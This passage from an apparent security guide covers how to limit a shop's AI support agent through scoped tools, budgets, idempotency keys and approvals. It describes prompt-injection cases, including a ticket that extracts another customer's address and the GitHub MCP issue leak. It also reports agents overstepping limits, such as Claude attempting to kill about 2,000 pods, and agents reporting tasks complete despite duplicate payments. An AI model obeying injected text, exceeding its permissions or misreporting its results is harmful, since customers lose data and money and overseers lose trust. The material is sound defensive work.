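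MiniScope added 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the scopes. The three proprietary models found the best set in 70 to 83 percent of cases, and the two open models did so in 20 to 34 percent. For tasks across several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as necessary, and Qwen3's permitted 2.19 times as many.

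Choosing the "narrowest" set of scopes takes some judgement. By MiniScope's measure, a scope that permits one deletion is narrower than one that permits ten harmless reads. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. If two sets would each be enough for the task and neither contains the other, someone has to decide which is safer. MiniScope also can't stop an attack that changes an argument within an approved scope, such as the recipient of an email.

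### Working out permissions from the task

Sharma and colleagues try to close that gap with PAuth, a system in which each service works out from the user's request exactly which calls it should accept. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit-card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it.
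2. At Chase, a language model that sees only the task and the descriptions of the tools translates the task into a short program. Ordinary code extracts the one transfer that Chase should expect: to Citi, for a quarter of the balance, and only if the balance is over 1,000 dollars.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed "envelope", which also records how Citi produced the figure.
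4. The agent asks Chase to pay 300 dollars and attaches the envelope. Chase checks Citi's signature, divides 1,200 by 4 and makes the payment.

If the agent tries to pay 301 dollars, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user for approval. An OAuth scope couldn't express this permission, because nobody knows the amount until Citi reports the balance. RFC 9396 and macaroons have the same problem, since both need a value or limit set in advance.

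Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, mostly from AgentDojo, and on 634 calls that changed an important argument, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth asked the user about all 634 calls before allowing them, so an attack could still succeed if the user approved it. With their original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without prompting the user. The other 29 left out details or referred to a file, and all of them ran after the researchers rewrote them. Translation cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, and each service involved has to pay for its own.

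The rewritten tasks were clearer than most people's requests to an assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent fill in missing details and highlight them for the user to approve before signing. A compromised agent could then insert an attacker's address, and the user would have to notice it. Each service also has to see the full text of the task, so an online shop might learn things meant only for the bank.

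PAuth would also suit the support agent badly because the agent's requests come from customers, whom the shop has no reason to trust. Permissions derived from a customer's ticket would allow whatever refund the customer asked for, so the shop has to set the agent's permissions itself.

### One login for each tool

The shop owns its database, so it can set narrow permissions once without showing anyone a consent screen. It replaces the administrator login with a separate login for each tool that needs the database. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, two of them might look like this, with passwords left out:

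```sql
CREATE ROLE tool_get_order LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, items, total, delivery_date)
  ON orders TO tool_get_order;

CREATE ROLE tool_refund_order LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (order_id, total, status, payment_ref)
  ON orders TO tool_refund_order;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON orders TO tool_refund_order;
```

The shop narrows its other credentials in the same way:

| Tool | Database login | Other credentials |
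|---|---|---|
| `get_customer` | Read names, delivery addresses and order numbers | Ticket system: see who opened a ticket |
| `get_order` | Read items, totals and delivery dates | None |
| `refund_order` | Read what a refund requires; change an order's status | Payment service: refund an earlier payment, up to 150 euros |
| `reply_to_ticket` | None | Ticket system: look up the customer's address; mail service: send from the support address |

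All these credentials stay on the MCP server, where the agent can't read them. The agent program holds only a token for that server. The token covers the four tools and one ticket, and it expires after 15 minutes. The shop also deletes the old administrator password from its scripts and settings files, since a password that still works could turn up again, as PocketOS's token did.

The new logins limit the damage if a tool has a serious bug. A bug in `get_order` can now expose what people ordered, but not their names or addresses, and it can't change any data. The worst case calculated for the tools stays the same, because that calculation assumed they had no serious bugs.

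The loss from a bug in `get_customer` could again reach 400,000 euros, because the tool's login can read every customer's name and address. The shop can reduce that loss by having the database filter the rows, so that each connection sees only the customer who opened the ticket. The filter works only if the tool's code can't change which customer that is. Otherwise, an attacker who exploited the bug could read the customers' records one by one.

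The shop now repeats its five test calls with the new credentials. The database rejects the query that deletes a customer and the query on staff salaries. The payment service rejects the refund of 5,001 euros and the request to list past payments. The refund to a customer who has not written in still goes through, because the payment service has no record of who opened a ticket.

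## Capping, checking and undoing actions

A compromised support agent can still refund 150 euros to one customer after another, up to 90,000 euros an hour, without exceeding any limit in its tools or credentials. To reduce that figure, the shop has to limit how many refunds the agent can make (*c* in the worst-case sum) or how much of the loss is permanent (*r*).

### Budgets

The server limits the agent's refunds by counting them and rejecting any call over the limit. It has to keep the count where the agent can't change it. Law Zava recommends such limits to stop sequences of calls that are each valid but harmful together.

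A budget of one refund per ticket stops an agent stuck in a loop from refunding the same ticket repeatedly, but an attacker can get around it by filing 600 tickets. A daily budget covers all tickets together. If it resets at midnight, the agent can use one day's budget just before midnight and the next day's just after, so the shop should count the refunds of the past 24 hours instead. An attacker could also use up the budget early in the day. Refunds beyond the budget should go to staff for approval so that honest customers still get their money.

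The server should reserve one use from the budget before it makes a payment. In tests, ToolFence's use budgets stopped repeated calls. ToolFence also keeps the use reserved while the outcome of a call is unknown. Li and colleagues release it only after confirming that the call had no effect.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) uses ordinary tasks to estimate a separate budget for each kind of work. The budgets are meant to stop attacks that waste an agent's resources, for example by causing repeated timeouts, but the shop can set its refund budget the same way. Suppose its logs record about 12 refunds of up to 150 euros on a normal day and never more than 18. A daily budget of 20 would then rarely interrupt anyone.

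Call budgets do little if one call can affect thousands of objects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the tool had accepted at most ten pods per call, the agent would have needed about 200 calls, and a budget could have stopped it early. Even a budget of one call would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database to a single permitted call.

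The server can also count rejected calls. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A support agent that requests three refunds in a row above its limit is probably confused or compromised, so the shop could suspend it.

### Delays, versions and previews

With delayed deletion, the server hides a record at once but erases it only after a set time. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before erasing anything deleted through its API. The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent can't erase the hidden copy. Law Zava advises keeping backups where the credentials that control the live system give no access to them, and practising how to restore them.

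Versioned writes protect changes in a similar way. When the agent changes a delivery address, the server saves the new address as version 8 and keeps version 7. The server can also require the agent to state which version it read, and reject the change if someone has since saved a newer one. This prevents an agent from overwriting a correction it hasn't seen. But a compromised agent can get past this check by reading the latest version first, and restoring the old address won't bring back a parcel already delivered to the wrong house.

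Some actions can't be undone. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example "An email sent cannot be unsent". The mail server can hold a message for ten minutes, but after that the shop can only send an apology. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, notes that payments and messages often can't be literally undone because they take effect in systems the agent doesn't own. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes.

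A preview call reports what an action would change without changing anything. An agent that means to delete one draft might learn from the preview that its delete request would remove 4,000. This helps an agent that has made a mistake, but a compromised agent can skip the preview or ignore the result.

The server can make the preview compulsory by splitting the action into two calls. `prepare_refund(order_id, amount)` saves the details and returns a reference number, and `confirm_refund(reference)` carries out exactly what the server saved. If the order has changed between the calls, the server should refuse. Lecture slides from UT Austin treat such a mismatch as a reason to stop and report the problem. A compromised agent that can make both calls will do so, so the second call needs a credential that only a person or a separate program holds.

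*Cordon* (2026) extends this idea to a whole task by holding back the agent's changes until a final commit, which comes before anything irreversible happens. Rolling back a failed task took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials. The tests checked for leftover changes to files, which are much easier to undo than payments.

### A refund that times out

Splitting a job into small calls gives it more places to fail. If each call succeeds 99 percent of the time, all the calls in a ten-call job succeed only about 90 percent of the time. With the primitive tools that the shop rejected, the agent could pay a customer and then lose its connection before marking the order as refunded.

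`refund_order` keeps the steps together on the server, but the server still has to call the payment service over a network. Suppose order 5512 contained the 24-euro kettle and a 60-euro toaster, and the customer wants a refund for the kettle:

1. The agent calls `refund_order` for 24 euros.
2. The server finds no earlier refund and asks the payment service to pay.
3. The payment service moves the money, but the connection drops before its reply arrives.
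4. The server reports a timeout to the agent and leaves the order unmarked.
5. The agent tries again, the server still finds no earlier refund, and the customer receives another 24 euros.

The shop's rule of one refund per order fails because the server never recorded the first refund. A payment service that rejects only refunds above the original payment doesn't catch the error either, since 48 euros is less than 84. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Never Sent* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an unnamed company whose agent refunded a customer three times for one return, after the refund tool timed out twice.

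### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying 24 euros isn't. An idempotency key is a unique label that a program attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a repeat. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets out how the server should respond to a request whose key it has already seen. If the first request has finished, the server returns a matching result without repeating the work. If the first is still running, it reports a conflict. If the details differ from those first sent with the key, it rejects the request.

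The payment company Stripe already accepts such keys. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* warns that a server error doesn't prove that a payment failed, and that a retry with a new key can start a second operation. A program should retry with the same key and details, but only for the first 24 hours, because Stripe may delete the key after that. If the outcome is still unknown by then, someone has to check whether the payment went through before repeating it.

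The model shouldn't choose the key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 trials when the prompt showed only that key, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it used the invalid key 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times. Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, always used the right key. But a compromised agent could deliberately use a new key for every payment, however capable its model.

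The shop's server therefore creates the key from the order number, such as `refund-5512`. The key leaves out the amount because otherwise the agent could get a second refund by asking for 24.01 euros instead of 24.00. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which every tool that writes data must use a key computed from selected arguments.

### Checking the result before retrying

Without a key, a program can check whether the refund exists before trying again. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana tested this in August with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in a simulated business system (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, 2026). One task was to create a customer record, activate it and send one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice.

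The simulation caused four kinds of trouble: timeouts after the server had received a request, changes that took time to become visible, partly completed actions and conflicts with other changes. At the highest fault level, the chance of a timeout was 35 percent. Half the agents simply retried after an error. The others used a wrapper, which is code around the tool that checked whether the intended result already existed. It retried at most once, with the same idempotency key, and only if the check showed that the action hadn't happened. Mansoor and colleagues ran each combination of task, fault level and method 25 times, for 300 runs in total:

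| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicates: plain retry | Runs with duplicates: wrapper | Tasks completed: plain retry | Tasks completed: wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
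| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

A smaller comparison suggests that checking mattered more than retrying. On the customer task with a medium level of faults, agents that checked but never retried completed about 80 percent of runs and produced duplicates in 20 percent. Agents that checked and then retried if necessary completed 72 percent and produced duplicates in 28 percent. Agents that retried without checking did worst, completing 58 percent and producing duplicates in 42 percent.

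The main comparison gives the wrapper an advantage, because the researchers told the other agents to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. With only 25 runs per combination, the reductions in duplicates on the customer task at low and medium fault levels also fall just short of statistical significance. Someone also had to write a check for each task by hand, and a check can be too weak. One that only confirmed that an invoice record existed would accept a half-finished invoice.

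Stronger models often check without a wrapper. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models, normally with instructions that every action should happen exactly once. When a reply was lost but an immediate check could show what had happened, frontier models produced duplicates in 0.5 percent of episodes and weaker models in 18 percent. But frontier models produced duplicates in 56 percent of episodes when the original request was still on its way, and in 74 percent when the network delivered a request twice.

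Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent finds no payment. The agent can't tell whether the request is lost or is delayed and will still go through. If it always retries within an hour so that lost payments get made, it will also retry when the original request is going to arrive after two hours, and the customer will be paid twice. Waiting longer works only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

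Keys work in both cases because the server ignores whichever request arrives second. When every write in Li's simulation accepted a key, agents attached one in 98 percent of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first attempt or changed it for the retry. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, because in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

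### Compensating actions and all-or-nothing calls

If a job stops halfway, software can sometimes reverse the completed steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga, a method from database research that divides a long transaction into smaller ones and gives each a compensating action, such as a cancellation for a hotel booking. *POLAR* (2026) mentions STRATUS, which keeps a stack of the agent's actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them.

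Compensating actions don't erase the original harm. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was without the money in the meantime. Compensating actions can also widen an agent's authority. To reverse a mistaken refund, the shop would have to charge the customer's card again, and a support agent with a tool for that could charge people who owe nothing. The shop should leave such corrections to staff.

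It is better to prevent the half-finished refund. A single database transaction can't cover the payment, which happens in another company's system, so the shop's server records its intention first:

1. In one database transaction, it marks order 5512 as "refund pending" and reserves a place in the daily budget.
2. It asks the payment service to pay, with the key `refund-5512`.
3. When the payment service confirms, it marks the order as refunded.

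If the second step times out, the server repeats it with the same key while the agent waits or moves on to another ticket. If the agent calls `refund_order` again, it is told only that a refund is already in progress. If the payment service returns no clear result within 24 hours, a staff member investigates. The money may still move some time before the order's status changes, but a retry can no longer cause a second payment.

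### Asking a person

A person can stop a harmful action that stays within every fixed limit, but only by reading the request carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

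An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than usual about the consequences. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change, which replaced most prompts with an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In an earlier test, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

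Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. The difference suggests that people read some requests, although they may often reject a plan because they want different code rather than because it is dangerous.

Narrow tools reduce the number of approval prompts, because low-risk reads such as `get_order` can run without approval. The remaining requests are also easier to judge, since staff can compare "Refund 180 euros for order 5512" with the ticket in a few seconds, whereas a page of SQL might hide a second change. Lasting permission is hard to grant safely for general-purpose tools, whereas permission to look up orders allows only that. Anthropic found that 43 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had approved rules such as "allow any Python program", which in practice allow almost anything.

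Many agent programs decide when to ask for approval by reading a tool's MCP hints, which cover properties such as whether the tool is "read-only" or "destructive" and whether repeating a call is safe. If a tool has no hints, programs are supposed to assume the riskier option for each, though they vary in how strictly they follow this rule.

The hints are useful for confirmation prompts, such as a dialog that lists the files an agent is about to delete. But the Model Context Protocol project (2026) stressed in a March post that they "aren't enforcement". A server can mark a tool read-only and still delete files when the agent calls the tool. An agent program should therefore ignore a hint that a tool is safe if it has no reason to trust the server.

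### The shop's daily limit

The shop lets the agent make 20 refunds in any 24 hours without approval. At 150 euros each, the worst case for refunds falls from 90,000 euros an hour to 3,000 euros a day. If nobody noticed for a week, the loss could reach 21,000 euros, so someone still has to check the refunds each day. The shop could also hold each refund overnight, but this would lower *r* only if staff reviewed the held refunds every morning.

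After 20 refunds, the agent's requests go to staff, who see the ticket, the order and the amount together. The server suspends the agent when more than ten requests are waiting, because the 20-refund budget would have little effect if staff approved everything by habit.

A daily budget is less useful for email, because the agent has to answer every ticket. The shop instead allows one reply per customer message. This prevents the agent from flooding anyone with email, but one reply is enough to deliver a fraudulent link or someone else's address.

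## Harm from combinations of permitted calls

The limits described so far each apply to one tool or one credential. A compromised agent can stay within all of them and still do harm by using the result of one call in another. The shop had this problem when it first replaced its general-purpose tools. At that stage `get_customer(customer_id)` could look up any customer, while `reply_to_ticket` could write only to whoever had opened the ticket. Suppose an attacker had opened a ticket asking for the address of another customer, C-20817:

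1. The agent reads the ticket, as it does with every ticket.
2. The injected text makes it call `get_customer` for C-20817, which it may do for any customer.
3. It puts her address in a reply, and the server sends the reply to the person who opened the ticket.

The server accepts all of these calls because each one is permitted. Limiting the recipient doesn't help, because the one permitted recipient is the attacker. The shop prevented this attack when it removed the `customer_id` argument and had the server identify the customer from the ticket, so the agent can now look up only the attacker's own address.

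A feature added later could reopen this gap. Suppose the shop lets the agent save notes and read them in later sessions. If the agent writes down C-20817's new address while answering her ticket, it can read that note while answering the attacker's ticket, without calling `get_customer` for her. Notes can also carry an attacker's instructions into other customers' sessions. To prevent both, the server should file each note under the customer whose ticket is open and return it only when that customer writes in again.

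### Untrusted text, private data and a way out

Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads content an outsider may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The last condition is easy to overlook, because an agent can pass on stolen data by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. A single tool can also meet more than one condition. An email inbox, for example, holds both private messages and text from strangers.

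Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three properties, the agent should have supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as refunds and deletions, which can do harm without leaking anything.

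Meta applies the rule to an assistant that reads and answers email. The assistant's developers could let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or require a person to check any draft to an untrusted recipient. Each choice makes the assistant less useful. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before gaining access to internal systems.

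The support agent has all three properties, since it reads tickets, has access to customer records and the payment service, and sends replies and refunds. The shop can't remove any of these properties without giving up part of the agent's job. Instead, it limits the customer records available in each session to that of the person who will receive the reply. Refunds fit Meta's rule less well, because the agent can make 20 a day without approval. The shop has in effect accepted some risk of loss so that it doesn't have to approve every refund.

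### A public issue that exposed private repositories

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025), by the security company Invariant Labs, describes how an outsider could steal data through GitHub's official MCP server. The company connected an agent to an account with one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing instructions for an agent. When the owner asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The leaked information included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

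No tool was malicious or faulty. The owner and the agent were both allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem just by patching its server. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, in a program that by default asked the user to confirm each call. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

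It suggests letting an agent use only one repository per session. A program between the agent and the server records which repository the agent used first and rejects calls that name another. This prevents the agent from carrying private data into a public repository, but also from copying a bug fix between projects. A credential that covered only the public repository would also have prevented the leak.

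That August, GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks a common kind of leak with little disruption to users, who can keep working across repositories. But a credential scanner is unlikely to detect private details such as a salary or a plan to move.

### Counting the combinations

With *n* tools, an agent has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triples:

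| Tools | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 |

These figures ignore order, which often matters because an agent has to read data before it can send it. If each order is counted separately, ten tools make 90 pairs and 720 triples. Replacing a broad tool with narrow ones increases these numbers, but the broad tool already allowed the same combinations, which a reviewer couldn't see from the list of tools.

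Developers can avoid reviewing every combination of three tools by recording which of Willison's three ingredients for a data leak each tool supplies. With ten tools, they make ten decisions instead of reviewing 120 combinations. If four of the tools read outsiders' text, three others read private data and the remaining three send data out, 36 of the combinations contain all three ingredients. Restricting the three tools that send data out would deal with all 36. This method finds only data leaks, so developers still have to look for other harmful combinations, such as a tool that changes a delivery address followed by one that ships a parcel.

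The shop has only six pairs of calls to review, and one of them still allows a leak. A compromised agent could look up a stranger's order with `get_order` and describe it in a reply to the attacker, who would learn what the stranger bought, what it cost and when it arrived. The shop could prevent this by limiting lookups to the customer's own orders, but staff would then have to answer questions about gifts.

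### Studies of harmful sequences

Reviewing tools one at a time turns up very few that could carry out such a theft alone. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for abilities that match Willison's three ingredients. After running the tools, they confirmed that 1,062 had at least one. Of these, 1,043 had exactly one and only two had all three.

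They then tried ten combinations of popular tools, ten times each, in the coding agent Cursor, with no person approving calls. Nine combinations leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials leaked data overall. The combination that never did had largely unrelated tools, so the model had no natural reason to use them together.

The choice of model made a large difference. When Zhao and colleagues tested one combination across several agent programs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted the attack in all 75 trials, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most of theirs. But these trials used only three fixed attack texts, and a real attacker could keep changing the wording.

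*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched the code of 10,121 MCP servers for dangerous combinations of tools. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the software asked a language model whether one tool's output or side effects could help the other do harm. It then joined suspicious pairs into chains of up to four tools. In one example, a tool refuses to run dangerous commands but checks only the command it receives. Another tool on the same server can write files, so an attacker can put the forbidden operation in a file, which the first tool doesn't check.

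The software reported 8,422 chains, most of which nobody has confirmed. On a sample of 100 servers, the researchers reproduced the harm in 19 of 20 reported chains. When they ran the last tool in each of those 19 chains alone, it never produced the same harm. Nine of the 20 chains involved three or four tools, so a review limited to pairs could have missed them.

Agents also often fail to recognise these sequences when the attacker is the user. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 483 sequences that looked harmless until the last step, and the attacks succeeded 91.2 percent of the time on average.

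Sensitive data can end up in the wrong place without any attacker. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) tested five models with access to eight ordinary MCP servers on 147 tasks, such as documenting a project or exporting an admin page. The study planted fake passwords and keys in files, databases and web pages, then searched the agents' later calls for the same strings. Some tasks required an exact copy, so the main measure covered only tasks, such as writing a summary or a script, that the agent could complete without including the credentials. GPT-5.2 copied credentials from one place to another in 11.5 percent of these runs and MiniMax-M2.7 in 41.3 percent, with the other three models in between.

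The route the data took explained more of the variation in copying than the choice of model did. Counting all tasks, GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 74.4 percent of runs that moved data from a web browser to local storage, but in none of the 39 runs where secrets were only near the files it was working on. Many of these copies stayed on the user's own systems, which is less serious than a leak to an attacker, but a key pasted into a report will go wherever someone sends the report.

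Detailed instructions about what to leave out reduced GPT-5.4's rate on the main measure from 13.9 to 0.3 percent. They were less effective with MiniMax-M2.7, whose rate across all the risky tasks in a smaller test fell from 50.9 to 26.9 percent. A general reminder about privacy had little effect on any of the three models tested.

### Keeping outsiders' text away from the tools

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Their June paper describes six ways to build agents that follow this principle to some degree:

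| Pattern | How it works | What it leaves open or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed set of actions and never reads the results | The agent can't act on what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading any outside data | Outside text can still change what a message contains |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A document can still get itself misclassified |
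| Dual LLM | One model uses tools but never reads outside text, and another reads it but has no tools | The second model's drafts can contain an attacker's words |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and hands outside text to models without tools | Outside text can still change what a message contains |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request after turning it into a query | The model can't refer back to what the user wrote |

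Most of these patterns are meant for cases where the user is honest and the danger comes from what the agent reads later. But the support agent's request is the customer's ticket, which is itself untrusted text. If the agent made its plan after reading the ticket, an attacker could use the ticket to dictate the plan. For a customer-service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend the action selector and context minimisation. They also suggest blocking access to other users' data for the whole session, as the shop now does with `get_customer`.

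If the shop split the support agent into one that reads tickets and one that makes refunds, it could allow the first agent to send the second only an order number and a reason from a short list, such as "damaged" or "late". An attacker could still choose a false reason, but couldn't give the second agent instructions.

This arrangement needs an extra model call for each ticket, and it loses detail. For example, a customer's request for a new kettle lid instead of a refund becomes just "damaged". The permitted values must also be tightly restricted. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubts that even a 30-character limit would be safe, since a determined attacker might fit a harmful instruction into a function name.

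*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes Tool-Guard, a system that divides an agent's tools into groups and has the agent plan again in isolation when a call looks suspicious. The paper reports that this made attacks negligible but used 1.5 times as many tokens. The attacks came from false tool descriptions, however, so the results may not carry over to attacks through text in tickets.

### Fixing the plan in advance

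Fixed plans suit agents whose users are trustworthy. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the agent only the tool it needs for the current step. If a plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent has no access to email during the calculation, so injected text can't make it send an email at that point.

A fixed plan can also be cheaper, because a large model writes it once and a smaller model or ordinary code can carry it out. The drawback is that the agent can't adjust the plan as it goes. If it plans to refund an order and then finds that the order was never paid for, it has to stop or make a new plan. If it makes the new plan after reading outside text, that text can again influence what it does.

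Making an agent follow its plan exactly doesn't protect the data passed between the steps. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a fraudulent message in the report and have the agent deliver it, even though the attacker can't add a step to the plan.

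### Tracking where data came from

Another remedy is to record where each piece of data came from and check that origin before the data goes anywhere. Google DeepMind's CaMeL system does this. According to Willison, a model that never reads outside text writes a program in a restricted language, specifying which tools to call and how to pass results between them. The system can then mark untrusted data and follow it through every step of the program.

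In the shop, anything `get_customer` returned for C-20817 would carry a label allowing only that customer to receive it. A draft reply based on that record would carry the same label, and the system would block it from being sent to anyone else. This would have stopped the attack in the attacker's ticket even if the agent could look up any customer.

The labels have to stay attached to the data through everything the agent does with it. If the agent saved C-20817's address in a note and the storage dropped the label, checks in a later session would treat the address as harmless. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a way to keep labels on returned values and stored data, so that systems such as CaMeL can use the labels in their checks. Developers also have to write the policies and make every tool supply accurate labels.

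Strict tracking can also make an agent much less useful, as CaMeL's low task completion in the tests by Wang and colleagues showed. A looser check lets more unsafe calls through. In a trial with only 39 pairs of runs, *MCPHunt* tested a guard that blocked calls containing credentials the agent had read earlier. On the route from browser to local storage, the guard reduced unsafe runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 79.5 to 51.3 percent, with no clear effect on task completion.

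### Whether these controls make narrow tools unnecessary

A developer might reasonably object that the shop doesn't need narrow tools if a system can fix plans in advance and track data. The shop could keep `run_query`, let the agent read anything and block only replies that contained someone else's data, which would save it from building a new tool for each kind of request. The GitHub case also supports the objection, since narrower tools would not have stopped the agent from reading a private repository and then writing to a public one.

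But controls on plans and data work only if the system can determine what a call does. Christodorescu and colleagues note that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar system, assume that the agent has "semantically-meaningful tools". `get_customer()` returns one customer's record, so the result can simply be labeled as private to that customer. But one SQL query can combine 40,000 customers' records into one table. Unless the system could work out which customer each value came from, it would have to label the whole result as private to all of them and then block almost every reply based on it.

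The same difficulty arises with agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting an account, because both may be button clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which instead checks the messages the browser sends to the website, using information from the site's developers about what the messages mean. The agent can keep its general-purpose tools only because the check happens at the website's endpoints, where each operation has a definite meaning. ceLLMate could check little on a site with one endpoint that accepted any command.

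The protection from a fixed plan also depends on narrow tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In the shop, a plan with one `run_query` step would permit the agent to look something up or to delete every customer record.

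Controls on data also don't prevent harm that involves no leak. An agent can refund 150 euros to someone who is owed nothing without revealing any private data, and it can do so by mistake as easily as under attack. Meta lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege.

The objection is stronger for some calls that only read data. If the shop had reliable labels on all its data, keeping `get_customer` and `get_order` separate would add little protection against leaks. The objection is also stronger for agents that do open-ended work, such as programming, because nobody can list in advance every operation they will need. Their developers may have to rely more on isolation and tracking, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current language models can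 offer reliable guarantees.

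## What narrow tools cost in calls, tokens and failed tasks

Suppose a customer with seven open orders asks the shop when each one will arrive. With `run_query`, the support agent could have fetched all seven delivery dates in one call. With the new tools it calls `get_customer` for the order numbers and then `get_order` seven times, which makes eight calls.

Narrow tools can cost a developer in five ways:

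- The agent makes more calls.
- The model reads more tool descriptions, and the developer pays for the tokens.
- The agent has more tools to choose from and picks the wrong one more often.
- The user waits longer, because the model has to decide on each call and the server has to check it.
- The server refuses some legitimate work, such as a refund of 180 euros.

The first four drawbacks come mostly from splitting a job into small steps, which a single-purpose tool doesn't have to do. `refund_order` serves one purpose and takes one call, while the primitive tools the shop rejected would have taken three. The fifth drawback comes from limits on arguments, credentials and budgets, and merging steps doesn't reduce it.

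### The arithmetic of a chain of calls

If each call succeeds with probability *p*, a job of *n* calls succeeds with probability *p* to the power *n*. This assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one.

| Success per call | 1 call | 4 calls | 8 calls | 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 66% | 36% |
| 98% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

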